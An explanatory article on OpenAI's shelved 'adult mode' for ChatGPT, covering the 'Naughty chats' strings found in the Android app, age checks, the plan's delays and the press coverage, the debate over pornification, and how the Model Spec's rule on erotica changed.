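# The "Naughty chats" setting in ChatGPT's app code and OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

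## What the adult mode was and what became of it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released in November 2022. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to write erotica for adults who had verified their age. Journalists, and soon OpenAI's own staff, called the plan "adult mode". OpenAI postponed it twice, then put it on hold in late March 2026 without setting a new date. A month earlier, the technology site Android Authority had found text for an unreleased setting, "Naughty chats", in the code of ChatGPT's Android app. The text was short, but it showed how the plan might have appeared to users.

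### What ChatGPT normally refuses

The measures that restrict what a chatbot produces are usually called guardrails, and ChatGPT has several layers of them. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It also trains the models to decline some requests and builds safeguards into the product, some of which depend on the user's age.

These rules have mostly barred explicit sexual writing. At the time of Altman's announcement, The Independent noted that the Model Spec listed "erotica and gore" among the sensitive content that ChatGPT should not produce, with exceptions for educational, medical or historical contexts. So ChatGPT would explain how contraception works but would normally refuse to write an explicit story. According to TechSpot, OpenAI has kept ChatGPT away from such material since its release, whereas Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI,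 has a "Spicy" mode and looser limits.

Guardrails make a response less likely but do not rule it out. OpenAI's help page *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says that one of them lowers the chance of certain responses but does not guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

"Reduce sensitive content" is a switch in ChatGPT's settings that is easy to confuse with Naughty chats but works in the opposite direction. Turning it on makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual or romantic role play. It is on by default for teenagers, who cannot turn it off themselves, and optional for adults. Adults who leave it off get ordinary ChatGPT, which still has guardrails.

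### The terms

Adult mode is the common name for OpenAI's wider plan to let verified adults have sexual conversations in text with ChatGPT. OpenAI never released a product under that name, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica. The plan would have kept some limits. TechSpot reported that Altman stressed ChatGPT would not become a generator of pornography, and A Crítica describes a scheme that would have opened some categories of content to adults and kept others closed. Because the product never came out, it is hard to say exactly what would have been allowed.

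Naughty chats is a setting that users aged 18 or over could have turned on to let ChatGPT use racier language on request. Outsiders know it only from strings, the interface text, such as button labels and setting descriptions, stored in an app's files. Android Authority found them through an APK teardown, which involves unpacking an Android app's installation file and searching its text and code for unreleased features. Adult mode does not appear in any of the strings that the site printed. Android Authority made that connection itself, which is reasonable given the subject and the age limit. It is not known whether Naughty chats was to be the whole of adult mode or only a milder part of it.

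An adult mode needs some form of age assurance, the general term for telling adults from minors. ChatGPT uses two forms. Age prediction uses a model to estimate whether an account holder is under 18 from information OpenAI already has, such as the account's age and the times of day it is used, so the user does not have to do anything. Age verification asks the user for evidence. An outside company, Persona, takes a live selfie or checks a government identity document, and in some countries does both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate but does not share the picture, which it deletes within seven days. Age prediction alone would not fulfill Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults", because it estimates a user's age without verifying it.

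Companion AI means a chatbot that a company sells, or a person uses, as a friend or romantic partner. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* gives role-playing apps and digital girlfriends and boyfriends as examples. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but some people already use it as a companion, and adult mode would have made that easier. Research on companion apps is therefore relevant to the plan.

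### From announcement to shelving

Altman announced in mid-October 2025 that OpenAI planned to launch the adult mode in December, when it expected to have its age checks more fully in place. The investor Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (an American campaign group) and others objected within days. Altman defended the plan in another post on X (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. On the 11th, at a briefing about the model GPT-5.2, its CEO of Applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters to expect it in the first quarter of 2026. The Verge's *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* (Peters, 2025) and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* both report that OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction first. The company was still in the early stages of testing its age-prediction model.

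OpenAI began the general rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. If the model predicts that an account belongs to a minor, OpenAI applies extra protections, including limits on sexual and romantic role play. When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer version. The company's announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), is almost entirely about the safety of teenagers. It doesn't mention erotica, but it says the system allows OpenAI to "treat adults like adults". Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) makes the connection more directly, saying the rollout comes as OpenAI "prepares to allow adult content".

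On 26 February, Android Authority's *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026) reported strings for the setting in version 1.2026.055 of the app. The article guessed that a launch would follow soon, which was reasonable with about five weeks left in the first quarter. It also cautioned that features found in a teardown may never reach the public.

Within two weeks the guess looked poor. On 9 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the launch to focus on work that mattered to more users, according to a company spokesperson. This time OpenAI gave no new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* already called the delay indefinite, but the statement it quotes, that adult mode "will take more time", implies that a release was still planned.

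Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that by 26 March OpenAI had confirmed to the Financial Times that adult mode was on hold indefinitely. In early March only the launch date had been in question, but the company now wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch the mode at all. The article attributes the pause to pushback from staff and investors. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for AI-generated video.

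On 18 August 2026, OpenAI instead launched a restricted version of ChatGPT for minors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. It includes a Study Mode that leads students through problems with questions, and it shows reminders when someone seems to be taking a shortcut with homework. Its limits on intimacy are stricter than the January ones. Besides blocking romantic and sexual role play, OpenAI's updated rules for minors bar ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. In *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Axios expected the launch to revive the argument over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all.

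Altman's October plan combined sorting users by age with loosening the rules for adults. OpenAI has built the age sorting and uses it to protect teenagers, but it has not loosened the rules for adults, at least not by releasing an adult mode.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, there were no reports that adult mode had launched or entered public testing, and news coverage since the start of November gave no new date. In September, A Crítica described the project as postponed without a date but not cancelled, and noted that ChatGPT might still refuse requests for explicit sexual material.

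OpenAI's help pages are consistent with this. *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, as it stood in late November, names neither adult mode nor Naughty chats, though one would expect it to mention an adult-only mode if there were one. It says that the teen protections go off, any link to a parent's account ends, and the user gets the "features and settings available to adults". *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, from the start of December, gives two reasons for a check with Persona: the law in some places requires one (it names Italy), and an adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly put in the teen version can use one to get out. It does not list access to sexual content as a reason.

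The help pages are fairly good evidence against a public launch but poor evidence about what OpenAI is working on internally, because the company could be testing something with a small group of users without having written a page about it.

### The kinds of evidence

Adult mode has never been available to the public, so nobody outside OpenAI has been able to study it in public use. The evidence is indirect, and each kind helps answer a different question.

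- App code: what had OpenAI's developers put into the app by late February 2026, and what would the setting have allowed?
- News reports about the find: how much did other outlets add to what Android Authority had seen?
- OpenAI's public statements: what did the company promise, and on what conditions?
- Accounts from people inside OpenAI: why did the company hesitate?
- Documents and laws on age checks: how would the age gate have worked, and what rules would it have had to meet?
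- Measured error rates: how often do such checks let minors through or turn adults away?
- Studies of users: how do people fare who have romantic or sexual conversations with chatbots?
- Tests, incidents and lawsuits: how have chatbots already on the market behaved, with adults and with minors?

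## What the app code showed

The three strings that Android Authority found in version 1.2026.055 of ChatGPT's Android app total thirty words. That is little evidence, but it is easier to check than a tip from an anonymous insider, because OpenAI distributed the file containing the strings and anyone can download it.

### How a teardown works

Android phones install an app from an APK, a compressed archive that holds the compiled program, images, screen layouts and tables of text. Developers usually keep the interface text in those tables so that translators can work on it without touching the code. A teardown can therefore reveal complete English sentences about a feature even when its code is hard to read.

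The first step in examining the code is to get the app file, either from a phone that has the app or from a public archive. APKMirror's *ChatGPT 1.2026.055* (2026) offers six variants for different phones, uploaded between 26 February and 3 March. OpenAI appears to build its version numbers from the year and the day of the year, which would date this one to 24 February. The release note on the page is "Minor Fixes and Improvements", carried over from a version numbered for December 2025, so nobody would have learned of a new setting from it.

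Next, the researcher unpacks the archive, then uses free tools to make the text tables readable and turn the compiled program into a rough version of its source code.

A large app can have thousands of strings, nearly all of them old, so the researcher then compares the tables with those of an earlier version and looks only at what has changed. Such comparisons usually mark added lines with a plus sign. Android Authority printed a plus sign before each of its three strings, so they were probably new since the earlier version it used, which it did not specify. OpenAI was releasing a version about once a week, so if the site used the one just before, the text entered the app in the second half of February.

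The last step, which does not always work, is to make the hidden feature appear. Developers often put an unfinished feature behind a feature flag, a switch that lets them turn it on for chosen users without releasing a new version of the app. RESONEO's *Weekly summary · 2026-W30* (2026), part of a public tracker of ChatGPT's configuration files, gives a count of 2,426 feature flags. A researcher can sometimes alter the app so that it treats a flag as on. The feature's screen then opens if OpenAI's developers have already built it.

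Android Authority's *ChatGPT changes could mean you never lose your place again* (2026), a teardown of version 1.2026.062, shows a new image-editing screen and a full-screen side menu. The site also found a "Fun facts" section for user profiles and a "Generate bio" button, but could not get either to work. Its article on Naughty chats describes no screen, so its evidence for the setting is text alone. The site either did not try to open a screen or tried and failed.

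### The three strings

The first string, "Naughty chats", was presumably the label of an entry in the settings menu. The name is jokey and doesn't indicate how explicit the chats could be.

The second string, the description, begins: "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask." The clearest limit is the word "language", as the sentence does not mention pictures or video. It is less clear whether the setting covers voice, because ChatGPT's spoken replies are language too.

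What "spicier" means depends on how ChatGPT behaved without the setting. DreamGen's *Is ChatGPT Going NSFW?*, a blog post from a company that runs an AI role-play service, describes a small test from early 2026. The company's reviewers set up a flirtatious scene at a wedding party that they thought should stay within a PG-13 rating. ChatGPT played along at first and wrote the scene reasonably well, but declined twice when they pushed it further. This was one informal test by a company with a commercial interest in promoting other products. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT was tame by default, and that its language could become much spicier without becoming pornographic.

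"Adult-themed" is vaguer still. None of the three strings contains "sexual", "explicit" or "erotica", the word Altman had used in October. OpenAI may only have wanted a polite phrase for a settings menu, or it may have meant something milder, such as swearing and innuendo. The age limit makes the milder meaning somewhat less likely. Apple's App Store listing rates ChatGPT as suitable from age 13 while noting that it may contain infrequent profanity, crude humour and sexual content, and OpenAI would hardly need an adults-only setting to allow a little more of the same. But the strings do not show where between innuendo and explicit sex Naughty chats would have fallen.

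The phrase "when you ask" means that turning the setting on would not have made ChatGPT flirt with users who hadn't asked for it. Android Authority noticed that this matched Altman's reply to a user that ChatGPT would not bring up adult themes unasked. It is unclear what would count as asking. A user might have had to ask in every message, or a single request at the start of a story might have covered the rest of it. Ambiguous remarks would have been harder to handle than explicit requests under either rule.

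The description ends with "Available to users 18+ only." It does not specify countries, subscription tiers, or how ChatGPT would determine a user's age.

The third string reads, "To help keep ChatGPT appropriate for everyone, some settings require age verification." The plural "settings" may mean that OpenAI planned several restricted settings, or OpenAI may have written a general notice that it could reuse beside any such setting. Naughty chats does not appear in the sentence, so connecting the two is an inference, though a natural one, since Android Authority printed them together and Naughty chats had an age limit.

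If OpenAI used "verification" in its usual sense, as opposed to age prediction, every adult who wanted Naughty chats would have had to provide a selfie or an identity document, even those the prediction model had already classed as adults.

### What Android Authority inferred

Android Authority said it had "no direct clues" about the age check but thought there was a good chance that the setting would rely on age prediction. Under that looser arrangement, only adults the system had mistaken for minors would need to send a selfie to Persona.

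Neither age prediction nor Persona appears in the strings. The guess was based on ChatGPT's existing age prediction system, whose launch Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) had covered five weeks earlier. It was reasonable to expect OpenAI to reuse a system it had just built, but the third string, read literally, fits a check for all users better than a check for only the few who were misclassified.

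Some of the article's other claims also go beyond the text. It describes the setting as a toggle, which is very likely right, though the strings do not describe the control. According to the article, the setting would remove "language and behavioral guardrails", but the second string covers only language. The erotica in the subheading comes from Altman's posts. The headline's "pornification", a word for the spread of pornography's style into ordinary culture and products, also comes from those posts in a sense, and the strings alone would not justify it.

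Android Authority also linked its find to adult mode more firmly over time. In February it wrote that the find aligned with Altman's comments. In its follow-up of 9 March, it described the find as evidence of a feature in the works for the "upcoming 'adult mode'". The later wording is probably correct, but it was based on the same thirty words, with no new code to support it.

### What strings cannot show

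The strings are reasonably good evidence that work was under way, because someone at OpenAI had written a name, a description and an age notice in the style of finished interface text, and the company had included them in its public app. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen next.

The strings in the app code contain no launch date. Feature flags let a company ship the text for a feature months before turning the feature on, or without ever turning it on. Android Authority nevertheless told readers that they would probably not have to wait long. Other watchers of ChatGPT's code have also been wrong about launches. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, admitted that it had recently seen tests pointing to a Thursday launch of ChatGPT 5.3, which "never came through".

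The strings also can't show how the model would have behaved. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, and the app mostly sends messages to them and displays the replies. The replies in Naughty chats would have depended on the model's training, its instructions and any filters around it, none of which are in the APK. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content. OpenAI could have added a description of the setting to the app without having solved that problem.

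The three strings also don't give the switch's default position, which an app stores in its program code or receives from a server. Çıtak (2026), in *ChatGPT’s adult mode to be called “Naughty Chats”*, wrote the day after the find that the feature was off by default. That would be the obvious choice for a setting of this kind, and the word "lets" suggests that the user would have to turn it on.

Android Authority's warning that predicted features "may not make it to a public release" was a standard caution, which the site also put under its 6 March teardown. It was not a sign of special doubt about Naughty chats. OpenAI did shelve adult mode in late March.

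### The CitronMode flag

ChatGPT's code contained another possible reference to the plan. DreamGen reproduced a screenshot of a flag in the interface code and gave the names CitronMode and CitronOnly. It interpreted CitronMode as referring to adult content and CitronOnly as referring to the age gate. The guess about CitronOnly is weak, since the name could just as well mean that something is available only in that mode.

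It is hard to establish who found the flag. DreamGen credits "one person" without naming them. Its post is undated but must be later than Android Authority's article, because it discusses Naughty chats. PiunikaWeb had reported "Citron Mode" as the internal name for adult mode by 7 March 2026, when it updated its story with news of the delay, so the flag was public by then. It is unclear whether the flag was found before or after Android Authority found the Naughty chats strings.

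The code name may be a joke, since citron is French for lemon and "lemon" is old fan-fiction slang for a sexually explicit story. But somebody may equally have picked it at random, so the name is weak evidence on its own.

Better support came at the end of March. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, OpenAI's internal name for the shelved erotic model was "Citron mode". Engadget gives the same name but also relies on the Financial Times, so the two articles count as one source. The match is also less independent than it looks, because the name had been in the press for almost three weeks by then. Still, someone outside OpenAI found this unusual word in the code, and people who knew the project used it too, so it is fairly likely that CitronMode was a switch for adult mode.

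There is no comparable evidence that CitronMode controlled Naughty chats. The simplest explanation is that staff used the name Citron, and Naughty chats was the name meant for customers. Each string in an Android app has an internal identifier, which often includes the name of the feature it belongs to. Android Authority published the text of the strings without their identifiers, but anyone with a copy of version 1.2026.055 could easily check them. Finding "citron" in the identifiers would largely settle the question.

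### How other finds turned out

Some features that outsiders spotted in ChatGPT's Android app, such as advertising, later reached the public. In late 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model* described ads in the Android beta, a test version of the app, as still unconfirmed. Apple's store listing for ChatGPT now includes advertising among the app's contents.

Messaging between users is a more instructive example, because the evidence built up in public. On 1 October 2025 Tibor Blaho, who regularly posts about unreleased AI products, reported references to direct messages under the code name "Calpico" in a beta of the Android app. Gülen (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Android beta includes direct messaging* that Blaho found more in a newer beta ten days later, including options to rename the assistant, block accounts and decide when ChatGPT should reply in a group. He also posted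 a screenshot with an icon for direct messages. OpenAI began releasing group chats that November, so at least part of what he had found reached users within about six weeks.

The Naughty chats setting was found in only one version of the app, with no published screenshot and no later finds. A series of increasingly complete finds is a better sign of a coming launch than a single batch of text. Even a series would not have ruled out OpenAI changing its mind late, as it did with adult mode.

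Other cases are hard to score because companies rarely keep a code name at launch. Windows Report's *OpenAI Tests New ChatGPT Task and Workflow Features Behind the Scenes* relayed the discovery of "Salute", a code name in the web version of ChatGPT for a feature that would let users create tasks, attach files and follow their progress. The article suggested that the feature might arrive within weeks. OpenAI may have released it under another name, made it part of another product or dropped it.

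Among the finds discussed here, Naughty chats is the clearest example of a feature that didn't ship. Such failures are easy to miss because launches get news coverage, while hardly anyone writes about a few strings disappearing from an app. These examples therefore don't show that most teardown finds ship. Without a full count of finds and outcomes, nobody can usefully estimate how likely it is that the next find will ship.

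### Later versions of the app

No outlet appears to have reported whether the three strings stayed in the app. Android Authority's teardown of version 1.2026.062, which came out eight days after its original report, does not mention them. But that article was about navigation, image editing and profiles, so the site had no particular reason to mention an old find. Its 9 March follow-up cited the February discovery but included no new code.

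RESONEO's tracker covers a later period but follows configuration files rather than the Android app's text. The headlines and short descriptions of its weekly summaries from mid-July to late November 2026 include a "clinician mode" in testing and many advertising features, but no adult setting. This is weak evidence that the files contained no such setting, because the summaries cover only highlights from as many as 97 items a week, and the entry for the week with 97 has no description. The tracker's interpretation of names is also unreliable. Its July summary lists o3 and o4-mini as "unreleased" models, although OpenAI had released both in April 2025.

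APKMirror lists versions of the app up to 1.2026.237, from late August, and a search of those files would show when the "Naughty chats" strings disappeared, if they did. The result would need careful interpretation, because developers often leave unused text in an app for months after they drop a feature, and they also remove text for reasons unrelated to their plans. In late February, an OpenAI engineer proposed a change to the public code of Codex, the company's coding tool, that referred to "GPT-5.4 or newer". Screenshots spread immediately, and PiunikaWeb reported that within hours the line referred to GPT-5.3-Codex instead. If the Naughty chats strings disappeared in March, OpenAI may have been abandoning the setting or only removing the text because of the publicity.

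## How news outlets retold the find

Android Authority published its find on 26 February 2026, and other sites began rewriting it the next day. TechBriefly (2026) published a version that day, and Çıtak wrote one for Dataconomy, a technology site with a German publisher. gentic.news' *ChatGPT's Android App Hints at Future 'Naughty Chats' Feature* (2026), also from that day, was written by a language model and is labelled "AI-Generated". The story reached Taiwan on 28 February, when Claire (2026) covered it in *Want to chat with ChatGPT about more “playful” topics?* for King of Computer Media, which has Chinese and English editions.

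None of the four articles describes opening the app file or includes a new comment from OpenAI. They were based on the same thirty words as Android Authority's report. Only Claire reprinted all three strings, so only her readers could compare the claims with the text. Everything else in the four articles came from Altman's old posts, OpenAI's earlier statements about age checks, or guesswork.

| | Android Authority | TechBriefly | Çıtak | gentic.news | Claire |
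|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App version | 1.2026.055 | 1.2026.055 | 1.2026.055 | 1.2024.171 | 1.2026.055 |
| Launch | Fairly soon | In development, no timeline; "launch" in the web address | In development | Possible, not imminent | Fairly soon |
| Warning that it may never ship | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Default | Not mentioned | Inactive until a user requests it | Off | Probably opt-in | Not mentioned |
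| Age check | Probably age prediction, with a selfie for misjudged adults | Mandatory verification | Selfie check required | Probably some age confirmation | Age prediction "widely speculated", with a selfie for misjudged adults |
| The word "erotica" | For Altman's plan | For the setting itself | For the setting itself | Absent | Absent |
| New reporting | The three strings | None | None | Names a different finder | None |

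### Where the claims grew

Android Authority forecast an early launch but included the usual teardown warning that features found in an app's code may never be released. Three of the four rewrites left out the warning. TechBriefly and Çıtak wrote that the feature was still in development, which suggests that it will eventually be finished. TechBriefly made a stronger claim in its web address, that OpenAI was "to launch" the feature. Claire repeated the forecast without the warning. Her page still says it shouldn't be too long before readers see the feature, although it shows an update on 5 August 2026, more than four months after OpenAI shelved adult mode.

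Only the machine-written article passed on the warning. It described the find as a sign of a possible direction and "not an imminent product change", which turned out to be the most accurate forecast of the five.

TechBriefly also wrote that OpenAI had not announced a timeline. That was true of the Naughty chats setting, but the wider plan for an adult mode did have a date. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* had reported in December that the age-prediction system might delay the launch. In late February, that report still offered more information about the likely launch than the strings in the app code did.

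The claim that the mode is off by default seems to come from a remark by Altman, who told a user in October 2025, "You won't get it unless you ask for it." He was talking about sexual content in replies. TechBriefly reported that the mode itself would stay inactive until a user requested it. Çıtak described it as "strictly opt-in and disabled by default", with explicit consent needed to switch it on. Neither the strings nor Altman's remark covers the default, so within about a day these reports had presented a sensible guess as fact.

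Both articles also made the remark look new. TechBriefly wrote that OpenAI "stated" it, but then quoted Altman's words and dated them to 2025. Çıtak wrote that Altman had "confirmed" the point, without giving a date. In a news story about a fresh discovery, a reader would naturally take that as the company's response.

Accounts of the age check changed the most in the retelling. Android Authority had only guessed at age prediction, but TechBriefly wrote that the code "confirms" mandatory age verification for the feature. The relevant string mentions only "some settings", and TechBriefly did not quote it. TechBriefly also confused age prediction with age verification by describing it as the tool that verifies adulthood, and Çıtak made the same mistake. Both wrote that users not verified as adults "must" send a selfie, but a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT has correctly put in the teen version doesn't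 have to send anything.

Claire stayed closer to the original here but overstated its support by describing one website's guess as "widely speculated". The guess was better founded than Android Authority indicated, because TechRadar had already reported that ChatGPT would infer users' ages before giving them access to mature content. None of the five articles mentions this.

Outlets also changed what they meant by "erotica". Android Authority had used the word for what Altman promised in October and for where the setting might lead, but TechBriefly and Çıtak describe Naughty chats itself as the "erotica-friendly mode". They may be right, but the strings are vague enough to cover something much milder. By 9 March, some headlines had also dropped the milder names for the wider plan. One example is Orain's *The erotic function of ChatGPT will not be fired until OpenAI improves* (2026), from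 a Basque news site ("fired" is presumably a mistranslation of "launched"). Altman's own wording justifies "erotic" here, because Orain was writing about adult mode as a whole. The headline is less reliable about the delay, because it makes a better assistant sound like a condition for the launch, whereas OpenAI's spokesperson had described a choice of priorities.

### How the articles depend on each other

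The wording of five articles from several countries suggests that they all go back to one report, some of them through another article. They therefore probably don't confirm the find independently.

TechBriefly and Çıtak share too much phrasing for it to be a coincidence. Both call the setting a "significant shift" in content policy, and both contain the words "will not be activated unless a user specifically requests it". Both also report that nobody could activate the feature yet. Çıtak attributes this claim to Android Authority, whose article doesn't contain it. The claim is very likely true, since no user reported seeing the setting, but it sounds like a test result and there is no sign that anyone ran a test.

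An error in TechBriefly's article may explain where the shared material came from. The article ends by saying that Ziff Davis, which it calls the parent company of both Android Authority and PCMag, sued OpenAI over copyright in April 2025. Android Authority has a different owner, but PCMag routinely discloses the lawsuit in its own articles about OpenAI. TechBriefly most likely worked from a PCMag report on the find and attached the disclosure to the wrong publication. If Çıtak used the same report, that would explain the phrases they share and the line about activation.

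Claire credits the discovery only to "someone" and cites her own site's Chinese edition as the source. Her opening, about chatbots that help people choose perfume, shows that the real source was Android Authority, whose article began the same way. Some of its claims changed meaning in the retelling. Android Authority wrote that OpenAI had "shown interest" in people's emotional use of ChatGPT, but Claire wrote that OpenAI had publicly declared that it hopes for deeper relationships with users. Android Authority also noted that the strings matched Altman's remark about asking first. Claire wrote instead that his position was consistent with "current chat records", which did not exist.

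The gentic.news article makes different errors. It credits the find to @kimmonismus, an account that posts AI news, and calls the account's owner a developer and researcher. That person may have found the strings separately, but much more likely passed on Android Authority's news. The error about the version number is harder to excuse. The article calls 1.2024.171 the latest update, but if OpenAI's numbers follow the year and the day, that version dates from June 2024, some 16 months before Altman announced the plan. Anyone who believed the number would conclude that OpenAI was preparing Naughty chats well before it said anything about erotica for verified adults.

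The article also leaves out Altman's October announcement. It presents the strings as a surprise, states that OpenAI has made no official announcement, and speculates about a paid add-on, for which there is no evidence. According to a note at the bottom, the site generated the text from "multiple verified sources" and checked it against a database of more than 4,300 entities, but the source line names only one X account. The page shows 130 views.

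Readers can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's plans from these rewrites beyond what was in the original, even on the points where the rewrites agree.

### The "pornification" headline

As the story spread, outlets made bigger factual claims and dropped most of the moral criticism. None of the four rewrites repeated the most striking word in Android Authority's headline. TechBriefly and Çıtak wrote about content policy and competitors, gentic.news wrote about "market differentiation", and Claire promised "playful" topics in her headline. Claire did ask whether such a feature might affect people's relationships or invite misuse, but she treated these as questions for the future.

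It is hard to tell how seriously Android Authority meant "pornification". The article ends with a sarcastic line about how the feature surely won't be misused. The site's 9 March headline was about ChatGPT's "horniest users", and on 26 March it broke the bad news to readers who had been waiting for adult mode. An outlet campaigning against pornography would not write like this, so "pornification" was probably part criticism and part joke. But other people make the same criticism seriously, and it deserves an answer.

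The headline was wrong, or at least late, in calling the toggle the "first step". *NSFW ChatGPT?* (2025), a post on the blog of the security company Malwarebytes, traces the idea to May 2024, when OpenAI wrote in its Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer sexual and other adult content in age-appropriate settings. A February 2025 update to the document raised the idea of a "grown-up mode". Naughty chats may still have been the first trace of the plan in the Android app.

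Media scholars have long used the terms "pornification" and "pornographication". *Pornification* (2007), a collection edited by Susanna Paasonen, Kaarina Nikunen and Laura Saarenmaa, uses the word to mean that pornography is becoming more visible and easier to get, and that the border between it and mainstream media is blurring. In *Striptease Culture* (2002), Brian McNair separates pornography from what he calls porno-chic, meaning mainstream art, advertising and pop music that borrow pornography's look without being pornographic. Clarissa Smith, in *Pornographication* (2010), objects that the word groups very different things together and tends to imply condemnation before anyone has looked at them closely.

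An optional text setting fits some of these meanings better than others. Much of the public worry about pornification concerns material that people see without looking for it, on billboards or in music videos. Naughty chats fits that poorly, because a user would have had to be an adult, find the setting and then ask for the language. Everyone else's ChatGPT would have stayed the same.

The objection about a blurred border fits better. ChatGPT is a general-purpose app that people use for homework and work emails, and its App Store rating starts at 13. If it also wrote explicit sex scenes, people would no longer have to go somewhere separate for pornography. An opt-in switch doesn't remove this objection, which is to this kind of product carrying such material, even if nobody sees it by accident. But the objection applies only if the material would have been pornographic, and the strings don't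 establish that.

The name may be the best evidence for the headline. "Naughty chats" sounds like an advertisement for an adult phone line, and OpenAI had apparently meant to put it in a settings menu. That is close to McNair's porno-chic, in which an ordinary product borrows the suggestive style of the sex industry, even if the content is mild.

### Replies to the criticism

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that adult mode would produce smut rather than pornography. Users could have had lewd text conversations, but ChatGPT would not have made explicit images, audio or video.

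The distinction between smut and pornography has some merit. Text doesn't show a real person's body, so a text-only mode avoids sexual deepfakes, and nobody has to perform in it. Readers also commonly use "smut" for explicit romance novels, which bookshops sell openly. But if pornography means material made mainly to arouse, a sufficiently explicit story qualifies, even if a spokesperson calls it smut. OpenAI's answer therefore limits the charge to writing but doesn't refute it.

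A more basic reply is that sexual writing for adults is ordinary and that adults can decide for themselves whether to read it. Altman took this position when he promised to "treat adult users like adults", and OpenAI had already argued in its May 2024 Model Spec that users should have flexibility within its rules. McNair makes a broader case, linking the spread of sexual material in the media to a "democratisation of desire", in which women, gay people and others gained more room to express their sexuality in public. He was writing about culture long before chatbots, so his argument supports tolerance of sexual media in general but doesn't settle anything about this product.

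ChatGPT's existing settings fit the argument that adults should have a choice quite well. OpenAI already lets adults make the chatbot tamer with "Reduce sensitive content", and Naughty chats would have given them a racier option.

There is also demand for adult AI services. Fortune (2025) cites a study by the investment firm Ark Invest, which found that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Defenders of adult mode can point out that people who want sexual chatbots will find them anyway, perhaps from companies with weaker safeguards. Critics can read the same figure as evidence of pornification. The figure measures how popular these services are, so it can't show whether they do harm.

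Some opponents reject the argument that adults should be free to choose. 404 Media reported that after Altman's October post, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation took the position that nobody, including adults, should do erotic role play with chatbots. An age gate and an off switch don't address that objection, which is about harm to the adults who opt in. Provided they work, those safeguards do address most of the concerns of people who worry mainly about children or about users who never asked for sexual content. Much of the argument over the headline comes from this difference, which the wording of a settings menu can't resolve.

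### The worry about romantic partners

In a second, passing criticism, Android Authority wrote that people were treating chatbots as a friend "or worse, a romantic partner", and that the strings suggested OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be "more than just friends" with its users. Claire repeated the observation but left out "worse".

This interpretation of the strings goes too far. Their thirty words describe a kind of language and don't mention companionship, a persona or a relationship. People can ask ChatGPT for an erotic short story without feeling attached to it, and they can also grow attached to a chatbot that never writes anything sexual.

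Still, the two are not easy to keep apart in a chatbot. Unlike a novel, ChatGPT answers the reader, and in role play the user is one of the characters, which is where the comparison with ordinary erotica is weakest. OpenAI's "Reduce sensitive content" page lists sexual and romantic role play in the same item. Android Authority gave no evidence about how such conversations affect people, but its aside raised one of the two questions that OpenAI wanted to research when it shelved adult mode.

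## What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI had been writing about adult content in ChatGPT for 21 months when Android Authority found the "Naughty chats" strings. Its statements became more definite until October 2025, when Altman named a month for the launch, and then became vaguer. They are good evidence of what the company was willing to promise at each point, but weaker evidence of why it changed course, because a company chooses which reasons to give.

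### The rule on erotica

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the Spec in May 2024 as a first draft that combined guidance the company already used. The draft had a broad rule against content unsuitable for a professional conversation, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited swearing. Brown (2024) highlighted in the magazine Reason a note beside the rule, in which OpenAI said it was exploring whether to offer such content.

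In the note, OpenAI said it was exploring the idea but did not commit to it or give a date. Quartz reported that some commentators took the note to mean that OpenAI was working on pornography.

The Model Spec also contains sample requests, with answers OpenAI would and would not accept. In one, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. GZERO Media reproduced the 2024 version of this example. OpenAI kept the request in the 2025 versions of the Model Spec but changed the answers.

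| | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule barred | Anything "not safe for work", including erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity | Erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | Same as February |
| Exceptions for erotica | None in the rule's wording | Scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts | Same, with "artistic" in place of "creative" |
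| Accepted answer to the train request | A refusal | A refusal or a non-explicit story | A non-explicit story |
| OpenAI's note on adult content | Exploring whether to offer it | Exploring how to offer it | Same as February |

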